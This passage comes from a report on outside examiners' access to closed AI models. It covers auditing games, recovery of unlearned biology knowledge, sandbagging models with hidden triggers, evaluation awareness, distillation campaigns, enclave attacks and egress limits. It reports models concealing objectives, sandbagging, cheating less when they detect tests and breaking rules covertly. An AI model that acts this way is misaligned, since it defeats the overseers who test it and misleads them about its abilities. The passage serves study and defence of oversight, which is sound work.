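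Tinfoil separated these effects by running the model step by step without the inspection tool. The running times below, in seconds, appear to come from a second model that Tinfoil does not name. GLM-5.1 figures are included where Tinfoil gives them.

| How the model ran | No enclave protection | Enclave protection | Increase | Increase for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sequence, no inspection | 0.445 | 0.494 | 11.1% | 6.7% |
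| Step by step, no inspection | 1.589 | 2.114 | 33.1% | not given |
| Step by step, with inspection | 1.567 | 2.168 | 38.3% | 33.4% |

Nearly all of the extra overhead comes from running step by step, and the inspection code adds little. The percentages understate how much slower the examiner's work becomes, because they compare two set-ups that are both slow. In the run with the unnamed model, inspection inside an enclave took 2.168 seconds, almost five times the 0.445 seconds for ordinary use without one. Most of that slowdown comes from turning off the recording, which would slow examiners who use this tool even without an enclave.

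McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest running only the inspected layers step by step and leaving the rest in the recording, but have not yet tried it. OrigaMI, which compiles inspection code into the recorded sequence, might avoid more of the slowdown. Even a fivefold slowdown would be tolerable for many examinations, since an examiner training a probe on a few thousand statements can wait overnight.

The GLM-5.1 test shows that researchers can record the activations of a very large model inside an enclave at an acceptable speed. The published timings do not cover steering or gradients. The model's weights were already public, so the output controls were not protecting anything valuable, and the test does not show that a developer would allow this with a closed model. With closed models, enclaves have so far been used only for questions and answers.

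Developers would also want to hide a closed model's architecture from examiners. The 2024 team hoped to do this by building on NNsight, but two years later Trask and colleagues still listed it as future work.

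## Which kinds of examination survive in each arrangement?

The case for giving examiners more than a query API dates from early 2024, when outside audits of the leading closed models consisted almost entirely of questions and answers. Casper and colleagues argued that such audits could not be rigorous. They gave the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. An examiner who only asks questions may find no pandering and still not know whether it would appear in other conversations. With access to the activations, the examiner could train a classifier to detect whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier could detect this, the model would probably lack the information it needs to pander in this way.

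Much of the evidence then came from image models, where attackers who can compute gradients find failures far more efficiently than those who guess. Casper and colleagues conceded that gradients are harder to use against language models, and that people writing prompts were among the most effective attackers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) was more favorable to black-box access, calling it the minimum for an informative audit because the answers an examiner collects are the ones the system gives in practice. It left open when an audit needs more. Researchers have since studied that question by planting flaws in models and checking which methods expose them.

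### Four teams and a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a flaw, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system that rewards a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four auditing teams found this objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

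The result favours deeper access, but the winning teams had both the weights and the training data, so the game cannot show how much the weights contributed. Searching the training data does not require the weights. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that needs only text access, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply and may include information that it leaves out when replying as an assistant. Only one team worked without the weights, so its failure may have been partly bad luck.

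### Prompting a model or altering it

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison on models that had supposedly lost dangerous knowledge. The researchers used eight unlearning methods, which train a model to forget a subject, to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B. They tried to recover that knowledge from the 64 resulting models, and one more from another group, with 11 attacks. Five attacks searched for an input that would bring it out, and six altered the model's activations or weights.

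The original model answered 70% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. The most successful unlearning method lowered the score to 26%, about the level expected from guessing. The best input attack raised it only to 28%, but the best alteration of the model itself raised it to 66%. An examiner who could only write prompts would have concluded that the model contained almost no knowledge of the subject.

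On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. AISI also supplied an input attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The fine-tuning used at most 128 examples and 16 updates to the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single update raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Training this brief could hardly have taught the models the subject from scratch, so most of the knowledge had presumably survived the unlearning.

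All these models came from one small original, so larger ones may behave differently. Fine-tuning can also overstate the danger of a closed model, whose ordinary users cannot alter it. Che and colleagues see this overestimate as a reasonable safety margin, much as engineers test a building under more weight than it will carry. An examiner can fine-tune a model without having a copy of it, and a fine-tuning API could be enough if the host accepts the examiner's data. Two of the five input attacks, however, relied on gradients, which a query API does not provide.

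### Models that pretend to be weaker

Sandbagging is harder to examine than unlearning because the examiner doesn't know whether there is anything to recover. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report a game that AISI ran with two partners, in which a red team prepared five models. To make two sandbaggers, the team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a much smaller one unless the input contained a trigger. The other three models were honest, but the team gave two of them suspicious habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, and padded the third, a small model, to look large.

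In the first phase, a blue team of three or four people had the weights of all five models but could not train them. The team spent 160 person-hours, mainly reading transcripts and prompting, and classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three honest models and recommended deploying only Cedar, one of the sandbaggers. Probes for deception gave better evidence and correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but the team did not trust them because they also reacted to an honest model's habit of using double negatives.

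In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored its full ability, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one honest model. But it lost confidence in its earlier, correct verdict on the other sandbagger, so it finished with two right out of five. The team had run out of time to train that model on the task where the model underperformed, and a later analysis showed that one correct answer would have worked there too.

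The same training raised some honest models' scores, so it removes sandbagging more reliably than it proves it. That may be enough for the pathogen question, since an examiner measuring a model's best performance does not need to establish why it did worse before. An API that formats the input itself could make sandbagging models even harder to catch by prompting, because the user might be unable to try their triggers. One sandbagger's trigger was a string of reserved tokens placed before the system prompt, and the other's was the indentation of the text describing the model's tools.

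The project had only ten models and one blue team, too few for reliable detection rates. The red team directly trained the models to underperform, but real sandbagging might arise differently and be easier or harder to find. In a practice round with simpler models, reading transcripts and prompting mostly worked, though one sandbagger went undetected.

### Where prompting did better

The best results for black-box methods come from *AuditBench*. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They instilled each behaviour in two ways and trained the model not to confess in two ways. The examiner, an AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if one of the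 examiner's ten final guesses was right.

With ordinary chat, Haiku succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools also worked only with text, and a helper model wrote varied prompts for each of them:

- continuing a raw text without the usual chat format (58.0%)
- writing the user's next message (53.2%)
- completing an answer that the examiner has begun (51.6%)

Without the helper, these tools did no better than chat, because Haiku used them rarely or badly.

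Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by more than three percentage points. Steering the model towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered model admitted to faults it did not have.

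In one case, Haiku had to discover that a model was biased against AI regulation. It succeeded once in 16 runs with chat alone and eight times with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features related to criticism of government. But it succeeded 15 times with each of two text tools. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and none of the tools for reading activations exposed this. When Haiku had the model write users' messages, the invented users claimed to work for Anthropic, and Haiku followed up on that clue.

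These results weaken the claim that examiners always need a model's internals, but they do not show that today's query APIs are enough. Prefill already fails on some of Anthropic's newer models, and examiners cannot use the other two tools if the host accepts only formatted conversations. The tool for continuing raw text also suited half the models unusually well, because Sheshadri and colleagues had trained those models on documents describing the models' behaviour. On the hardest group, which learned from example conversations, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Skilled people might also learn more from noisy activations than Haiku did.

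The experiments tested different kinds of flaw, so they disagree less than they seem to. Most of the behaviours in *AuditBench* appear in a model's answers once the examiner finds the right subject, so a wide range of prompts works well. The unlearned and sandbagging models give answers that look like ignorance, and further training is a more direct way to test whether it is real. This explanation is untested, because nobody has tried both sets of tools on both kinds of flaw. All these experiments also used open-weight models with planted flaws, and planted flaws may leave clearer traces than accidental ones.

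### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave well in a test because it detects that it is being tested. This evaluation awareness is now the strongest reason for giving examiners deeper access, because it casts doubt on good results in particular. An examiner who sees a model refuse to deceive in a test has to ask whether it would also refuse in ordinary use.

Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether written speculation by OpenAI's o3 about being in a test affects its behaviour. They edited the reasoning o3 writes before it acts and counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), removing the speculation raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. The speculation itself therefore seems to have caused some of the good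 behaviour. Most API users cannot repeat the experiment, because hosts now hide or lock the reasoning.

Reading the reasoning is not always enough either, since a model may recognise a test without writing this down. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview, using probes and a tool that puts activations into words, and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model expressed. A related method later found signs of awareness in 16% of cases where the model had said nothing. These rates depend on the tools being right, and the double negatives in the AISI game show how a probe can go wrong. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test recognition in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

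Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should have access to the raw reasoning, fine-tuning, activations and any steering controls that the developer's own testers use. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from such a rule, but its argument does not depend on that interest. A host could offer steering as an API switch, so examiners would not need to run their own code to use it.

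Evaluation awareness may become harder for examiners to detect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. If a model suspected a test in almost every run, an examiner would have hardly any unsuspicious runs for comparison, and someone would have to create them by editing the model's reasoning or steering the model. Chinese models show evaluation awareness as well as American ones. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) describes research in which Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated.

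Outsiders can use prompts alone to partly measure how a model's behaviour changes when it believes it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When one added sentence said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Examiners can tell a model that it is being tested, but they have no reliable way to persuade a suspicious model that it isn't.

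Awareness of a test does not always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its performance substantially. A false description shifted performance in the opposite direction from a true one. The gap between test and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

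An examiner therefore has to measure the difference between tests and real use for each model and kind of test, rather than assume that the model is worse in use. Hsu and Arnesen needed records of real use to make this comparison, which developers have but outsiders usually lack, and none of the three access arrangements supplies these records. An examiner could instead work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will review OpenAI's alignment tests onsite.

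### Asking questions of the training data

An examiner can avoid some of these problems by inspecting the model's training data, which does not depend on how the model behaves in a test. EleutherAI, a research group known for its open models, tried this with OpenMined by hosting a private set of more than 200,000 documents. An outside evaluator used PySyft to search the set for three fairly harmless biological agents that stood in for dangerous pathogens. Most of the documents were ordinary web text, and AISI supplied a private collection with many references to the agents.

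As in the enclave pilots, the evaluator wrote the code using mock data, and the host approved it before running it. The code here was a keyword search. EleutherAI also inspected the results and released only a summary, so the evaluator never saw the documents. In the table, precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search found.

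| Search term | Share of all documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis (a soil bacterium) | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| RSV (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| influenza | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The search showed whether the data mentioned each agent. But it missed two fifths of the relevant documents on RSV, and almost nine in ten of the documents it returned for that term were irrelevant. The organisers could calculate these figures only because they already knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator searching a developer's real data would not know how much the search had missed, so EleutherAI advises measuring a search's performance elsewhere first.

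The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI to run the approved code on the promised data. An enclave could prove which code ran on which file, but the evaluator would need further evidence that the model was actually trained on that file.

### What each arrangement preserves

The table below covers only what outside examiners have done or could do, because developers' staff can already do all of this on their own closed models. Examiners with their own copy normally have an open-weight model, so no cell in the last column is marked "shown on a closed model".

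| Kind of examination | Query API | Remote execution | Enclave | Own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Shown on a closed model | Shown only on open models | Shown on a closed model | Shown only on open models |
| Capability ceilings | Shown on a closed model | Possible in principle | Possible in principle | Shown only on open models |
| Probing and steering | Lost | Shown only on open models | Shown only on open models | Shown only on open models |
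| Fine-tuning tests | Shown on a closed model | Shown only on open models | Possible in principle | Shown only on open models |
| Open-ended weight analysis | Lost | Possible in principle | Lost | Shown only on open models |
| Training-data questions | Lost | Possible in principle | Possible in principle | Lost |
| Study of the deployed product | Shown on a closed model | Possible in principle | Possible in principle | Lost |

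Examiners can learn a great deal about a model's **capability ceiling** through a query API, as AISI did when it jailbroke GPT-5.5. The true ceiling may be higher than their best result, especially if the model is sandbagging and the host doesn't allow fine-tuning. Remote execution and enclaves could both support stronger tests, but the published trials did not attempt such tests on closed models.

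The enclave's entry for **probing and steering** is based on activations recorded from GLM-5.1, since the published figures do not cover steering. OpenAI, the best-known example of API access for **fine-tuning tests**, will stop taking new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027. The enclave's hardware does not rule out fine-tuning, but neither double-blind pilot tried it.

**Open-ended weight analysis** suffers most from controlled access, because the examiner chooses each step after seeing the last result. A remote-execution service could support this work if its host allowed many requests and fairly large downloads, but the host of a hazardous model has reason to limit both. The table lists the work as lost in an enclave because waiting for both parties to approve every new program would make it too slow to be practical.

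For **training-data questions**, remote execution counts only as possible in principle because the demonstration used EleutherAI's collection, not a leading developer's training set. Having the weights is of limited help because they are not a searchable record of the data. An examiner with token probabilities or a copy of the model can run a membership inference test, which estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. Tlaie and Farrell class such tests as grey-box methods. The tests can provide clues about texts the examiner already has, but they cannot list the rest of the training data.

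For **study of the deployed product**, a query API, the simplest arrangement, has an advantage over a copy of the weights. Customers use a model together with its system prompt, filters and tools, which a copy of the weights does not include. An examiner can test the whole system through the API but cannot test the filters separately from the model, as Casper and colleagues point out. The product also keeps changing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend continuous automated checks of the API alongside occasional deeper audits.

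An API shows examiners only how the product responds to them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment. Outsiders can run their own fixed tests and adversarial audits through an API. Monitoring would require access to other people's conversations, which raises privacy questions that none of the three arrangements was designed to settle.

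## Does wider access put the weights or the dangerous knowledge at risk?

Deeper access would let outside examiners fine-tune a hazardous model, read its activations and question a version that doesn't refuse. Developers who decline to offer this access often cite security, which covers both the risk that someone obtains the weights and the risk that someone gets dangerous help from the model. A precaution that works well against one risk may do nothing about the other.

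### A stolen copy and a dangerous answer

Weights have leaked before. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, give the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta distributed to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. All three access arrangements exist largely to prevent such leaks. Enclaves and egress limits make it harder to copy the weights out.

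Someone who wants to grow a pathogen needs only a few good answers from the model, not the weights. An examiner who may freely query a helpful-only model can get those answers however secure the hardware is. The enclave's encryption does not change what the model writes, and useful instructions may take up only a few kilobytes, which almost any egress limit would allow. The precautions that help here are choosing examiners carefully, restricting what they may ask and keeping a record of what they did.

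A double-blind evaluation makes the last of these harder. Google could not see AVERI's prompts or Gemini's answers in the 2026 pilot. If the model had been a helpful-only version of something more capable, a dishonest examiner could have collected real help with a weapon, and Google could not have noticed. One remedy is to put the checks inside the enclave. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) suggests requiring every run of a model to pass through access controls, safety filters and logging, so that nobody has to read users' conversations. But a filter that blocks dangerous answers would also block the answers a test of dangerous abilities is meant to collect.

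Another remedy is to grade the answers inside the enclave and release only a score, so the examiner learns how much the model knows without seeing the dangerous information. This requires a program that can grade expert answers reliably, whereas AVERI used its own staff to grade Gemini's answers.

### The RUSI taskforce's matrix

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote their paper for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. The taskforce consulted 39 experts from AI companies, testing organisations, government and elsewhere, and Google supported the project. It defined seven kinds of security risk in giving third parties access to closed models:

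- **Model theft:** an adversary gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation.
- **Capability reconstruction:** an adversary learns enough about how the developer made the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** an adversary alters the model, for instance by planting a hidden behaviour.
- **Safety bypass:** a user gets past the safeguards with a jailbreak or similar trick.
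- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** an adversary steals an examiner's login.
- **Access persistence:** an account still works after the examination has ended, and an adversary uses it.

The taskforce treats weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other risks. The matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access clearly helps, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. A dash marks a risk the taskforce considered not applicable.

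| Access to | Theft | Recon-struction | Manipu-lation | Safety bypass | Weapon-isation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
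| System settings | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing hardware | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk, and ordinary queries and evaluation data carry the least overall. These ratings are expert judgements, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The examples for each risk mostly come from settings other than third-party evaluation, so they show that an attack is possible but not that examiners often cause one.

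The matrix rates even the most basic access high for safety bypass and medium for weaponisation. It does not rate helpful-only models separately, though such models need no bypass. The taskforce also proposes different controls for theft and weaponisation. It recommends enclaves and environments that block exports to guard against theft. For weaponisation, it recommends vetting, access that depends on an examiner's clearance or task, and rules for reporting dangerous findings.

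Manipulation is a separate problem, which a host can largely prevent through system design. An examiner who fine-tunes or steers a model endangers other users only if those users receive the altered version, and NDIF and fine-tuning APIs already keep altered versions away from them.

### Rebuilding or imitating a model through its answers

Query access protects the weights well but not perfectly. Nicholas Carlini and other researchers showed in 2024 that outsiders could recover part of a commercial language model through its API. Earlier work had recovered some of GPT-2's training data. Hurel and colleagues cite both as evidence of partial reconstruction but give no case of anyone rebuilding a whole large model from its outputs.

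Imitation is a much larger practical problem. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies do this legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can do it covertly. The competitor never obtains the original weights but still gets a model with some of the same abilities, and has no obligation to keep the same safeguards.

The known scale of distillation attacks grew quickly in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, and Moonshot's had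 more than 23 million in the same months. Both reports count only what Anthropic detected, so better detection may explain part of the increase.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but US government agencies have made similar accusations. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) states that six companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's two reports, have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

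Imitation can also spread hazardous abilities that the imitator did not ask about. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model could help with dangerous biology or cyberattack tasks even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. Because general reasoning ability carries over, an imitator can acquire some of the relevant skill even if questions about pathogens are blocked.

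Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have since cut the amount of data that imitators collect by 90 to 99 percent. The company has also seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. This is some evidence that restricting a model to selected organisations keeps imitators away, though they may have found the public models easier to reach.

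Some of these defences also make examiners' work harder. Imitators want the reasoning that a model writes before answering, which is also where Apollo found signs that GPT-5.5 recognised a test. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the October announcement, describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Showing only summaries therefore makes imitation less effective but does not prevent it, and it keeps every ordinary examiner from reading the original text.

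Imitation on this scale takes far more queries than most examinations do. A $1,000 research grant buys about 12,500 answers from Claude Fable 5.2. Xiaomi's campaign, the smallest for which Anthropic gives a total, involved 32 times as many exchanges, and Alibaba's about 12,000 times as many. Anthropic found that distillation can work with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, so these ratios do not establish a safe limit. But a host could show raw reasoning only to a few hundred known examiners and cap the number of answers each receives, which would give an imitator much less material than the open market does.

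### Attacks on enclaves

An enclave is meant to keep secrets from whoever runs the machine, so a flaw in one mainly benefits the operator. In the Gemini pilot, Google ran the machine and already had the weights, so a successful attack would have exposed AVERI's prompts. If another company had hosted the test, the weights would have been at risk too. Most attacks on enclaves require control of the server, so a remote examiner who only receives results would have difficulty using them.

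Researchers keep finding such attacks. BadRAM, published in 2025, made different addresses in a server's memory lead to the same place. That approach is impractical on newer DDR5 memory, but in September 2026 a team from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google announced an attack that works on it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small device that causes a processor to read old data as though it were current. The parts cost $159, and someone can install the device in minutes during a single visit. The attacker must also control the server's software, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

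DDRop affects enclaves on both Intel and AMD processors. On Intel processors, the researchers used it to read a protected machine's memory and to forge attestation. A stricter Intel setting blocks the memory reads but not the forgery. Forged attestation is especially serious for a double-blind test, because both parties rely on attestation before they send anything. A developer could check an attestation report that looks genuine and then load its weights into a machine running an attacker's software.

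Some attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's enclaves that lets a malicious host read protected memory or forge attestation reports. Another weakness is that attestation identifies the software on a machine but not the machine's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could let a user check a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

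Chip makers routinely respond to physical attacks by saying that their products do not claim to resist them. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI confirms in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the makers explicitly exclude these attacks, along with tampering in their own supply chains. The exclusion is clear enough in technical documents, but cloud companies often sell enclaves as protection from the cloud company itself, whose staff have physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways an attacker might get physical access. The chip makers' reply also does not cover an attack like Mior, because the main purpose of an enclave is to protect against the host's software.

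ANSSI concludes that enclaves are not secure enough to protect data from a targeted attack by a hostile administrator. It advises users who distrust a cloud provider that much to choose another provider or use their own guarded hardware. The agency still recommends enclaves as an additional layer of defence, because they make many attacks harder, including spying by other customers of the same cloud. It also notes that customers cannot check all the software in current cloud enclaves that protect a whole virtual machine. AVERI similarly had to accept some code it could not inspect.

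For a hazardous model, ANSSI's advice suggests running the enclave at a guarded site whose operator both parties already trust. The enclave would protect against mistakes, curious staff and outside hackers, while locks, inspections and contracts would protect against the operator. This gives up part of the original appeal of enclaves, which was that neither party would have to trust the host. But the weights have to sit on servers anyway, and a developer that rents those servers already faces many of the same attackers.

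### How much data may leave

An egress limit provides a second barrier in case an examiner's code gets hold of the weights. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. If 100 examiners may each take out 1 gigabyte a day, together they could move the whole file in 20 days. At 50 megabytes a day each, they would need 400 days, by which time the model might be obsolete.

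This worst case assumes that every examiner colludes, or one thief controls all their accounts, and that the host never notices. It may still overstate the time needed, because a thief might settle for a compressed copy. At four bits per parameter, the file would shrink to half a terabyte and take 100 days at the lower limit.

A host can enforce such a limit physically. Gloria Z points out that a network cable's capacity restricts how much data can leave even if other security measures fail. Five gigabytes a day is less than half a megabit per second, slower than early home broadband. A connection this slow could work only for a separate research machine, because a commercial service has to send text to all its customers.

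The difficulty is that activations take up so much space. If the model has 100 layers and each hidden state contains 16,384 numbers, the activations for a single token take up

100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 megabytes.

A daily allowance of 50 megabytes therefore covers the activations for about 15 tokens, roughly one sentence. At that rate, the 5.9-gigabyte recording that Desai and colleagues calculated for a much smaller model would take 118 days to download.

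The limit also becomes tighter as more people gain access. If the host wants a theft to take at least 400 days however many examiners there are, it has to divide a fixed total of 5 gigabytes a day among them:

| Examiners | Daily share of each | Tokens with full activations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 megabytes | about 150 |
| 100 | 50 megabytes | 15 |
| 1,000 | 5 megabytes | 1 |

A host that counts only total data must therefore choose between admitting many examiners and allowing large downloads. It can ease this trade-off by letting examiners analyse the activations on its own machines. A simple probe for one layer of this model needs about 16,400 numbers, or 33 kilobytes, so an examiner could download about 1,500 finished probes within the 50-megabyte limit. The limit would then mainly hinder open-ended exploration.

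The same limit offers almost no protection against imitation, because text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, 50 megabytes holds 12.5 million tokens, enough for 6,250 answers of 2,000 tokens each. A hundred examiners could collect 625,000 such answers in a day, more than the roughly 400,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Xiaomi over 20 days. A host that fears imitation has to limit the number of answers as well as the amount of data.

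### Compared with the developer's own staff

No precaution eliminates either danger. Supporters of wider access argue that outside access should be judged by how much risk an examiner adds to what the developer already accepts. The developer's own employees may be able to query helpful-only versions, fine-tune models and inspect activations, and some can reach the weights. Employees pose risks too. Hurel and colleagues mention a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputing centres.

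Suppose 1,000 employees have access and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious leak in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 9.5%. Adding 200 equally risky examiners raises it to 11.3%. If egress limits and other controls make each examiner only a tenth as risky as an employee, the total rises from 9.5% to only 9.7%.

The result depends on examiners being no more dangerous than staff, which is disputable. A developer can screen its employees, issue their computers and watch how they use its systems. Examiners work for many institutions, some with weak security, and a thief needs to find only one careless group. A spy might also find it easier to pose as a researcher than to get a job at the developer. But the controls that restrain examiners would also be useful inside the company. A developer that builds an interface safe enough for its less trusted employees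 has already done much of the work needed to give outsiders access.

The risk of an examiner getting dangerous help from a model should be judged against what people outside the developer, as well as its staff, can already get. An examiner who uses the public API adds almost nothing to that risk. One who receives a helpful-only version of an unreleased model may gain abilities that few other people have, but that advantage shrinks as open-weight models catch up.

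## Who is let in, and who decides?

The risk of wider access depends largely on who the examiners are, so developers of restricted models choose whom they admit. By June 2026, Anthropic had offered about 200 organisations a model it considered too dangerous for general release, so that they could use it to protect important software rather than to examine it. Far fewer outsiders have the job of examining such models. During 2026, the US government gained influence over both groups.

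### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding security flaws. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The scheme, Project Glasswing, let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

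By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It chose them because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

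These criteria make sense for distributing a defensive tool, but they don't select people who will examine the model. A water company that scans its own code with Mythos learns a good deal about which flaws the model can find, but very little about whether it would deceive its users or sandbag in a test. Anthropic did promise to prioritise safety testers in later expansions, along with infrastructure providers and maintainers of open-source software.

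### How the US government became involved

The South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, to the general public in early June. Within days, the Trump administration blocked foreign governments, companies and individuals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers, including Americans, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

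*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two early partners, Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Two weeks after the order, the government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department removed its restrictions on both models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach volatile and argued that it undercut safety work around the world.

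Officials kept their influence over admission after the restrictions ended. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two anonymous sources disputed this.

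### The few named examiners

The same few organisations recur as outside examiners of closed models. Apollo Research and AISI both tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5, and AISI also tested Mythos 5. METR and Apollo receive reasoning text from OpenAI. AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute were the examiners in the enclave pilot with Gemini. When a model has only two known examiners, excluding one halves the known group. These counts are minimums, because developers may use testers they don't name.

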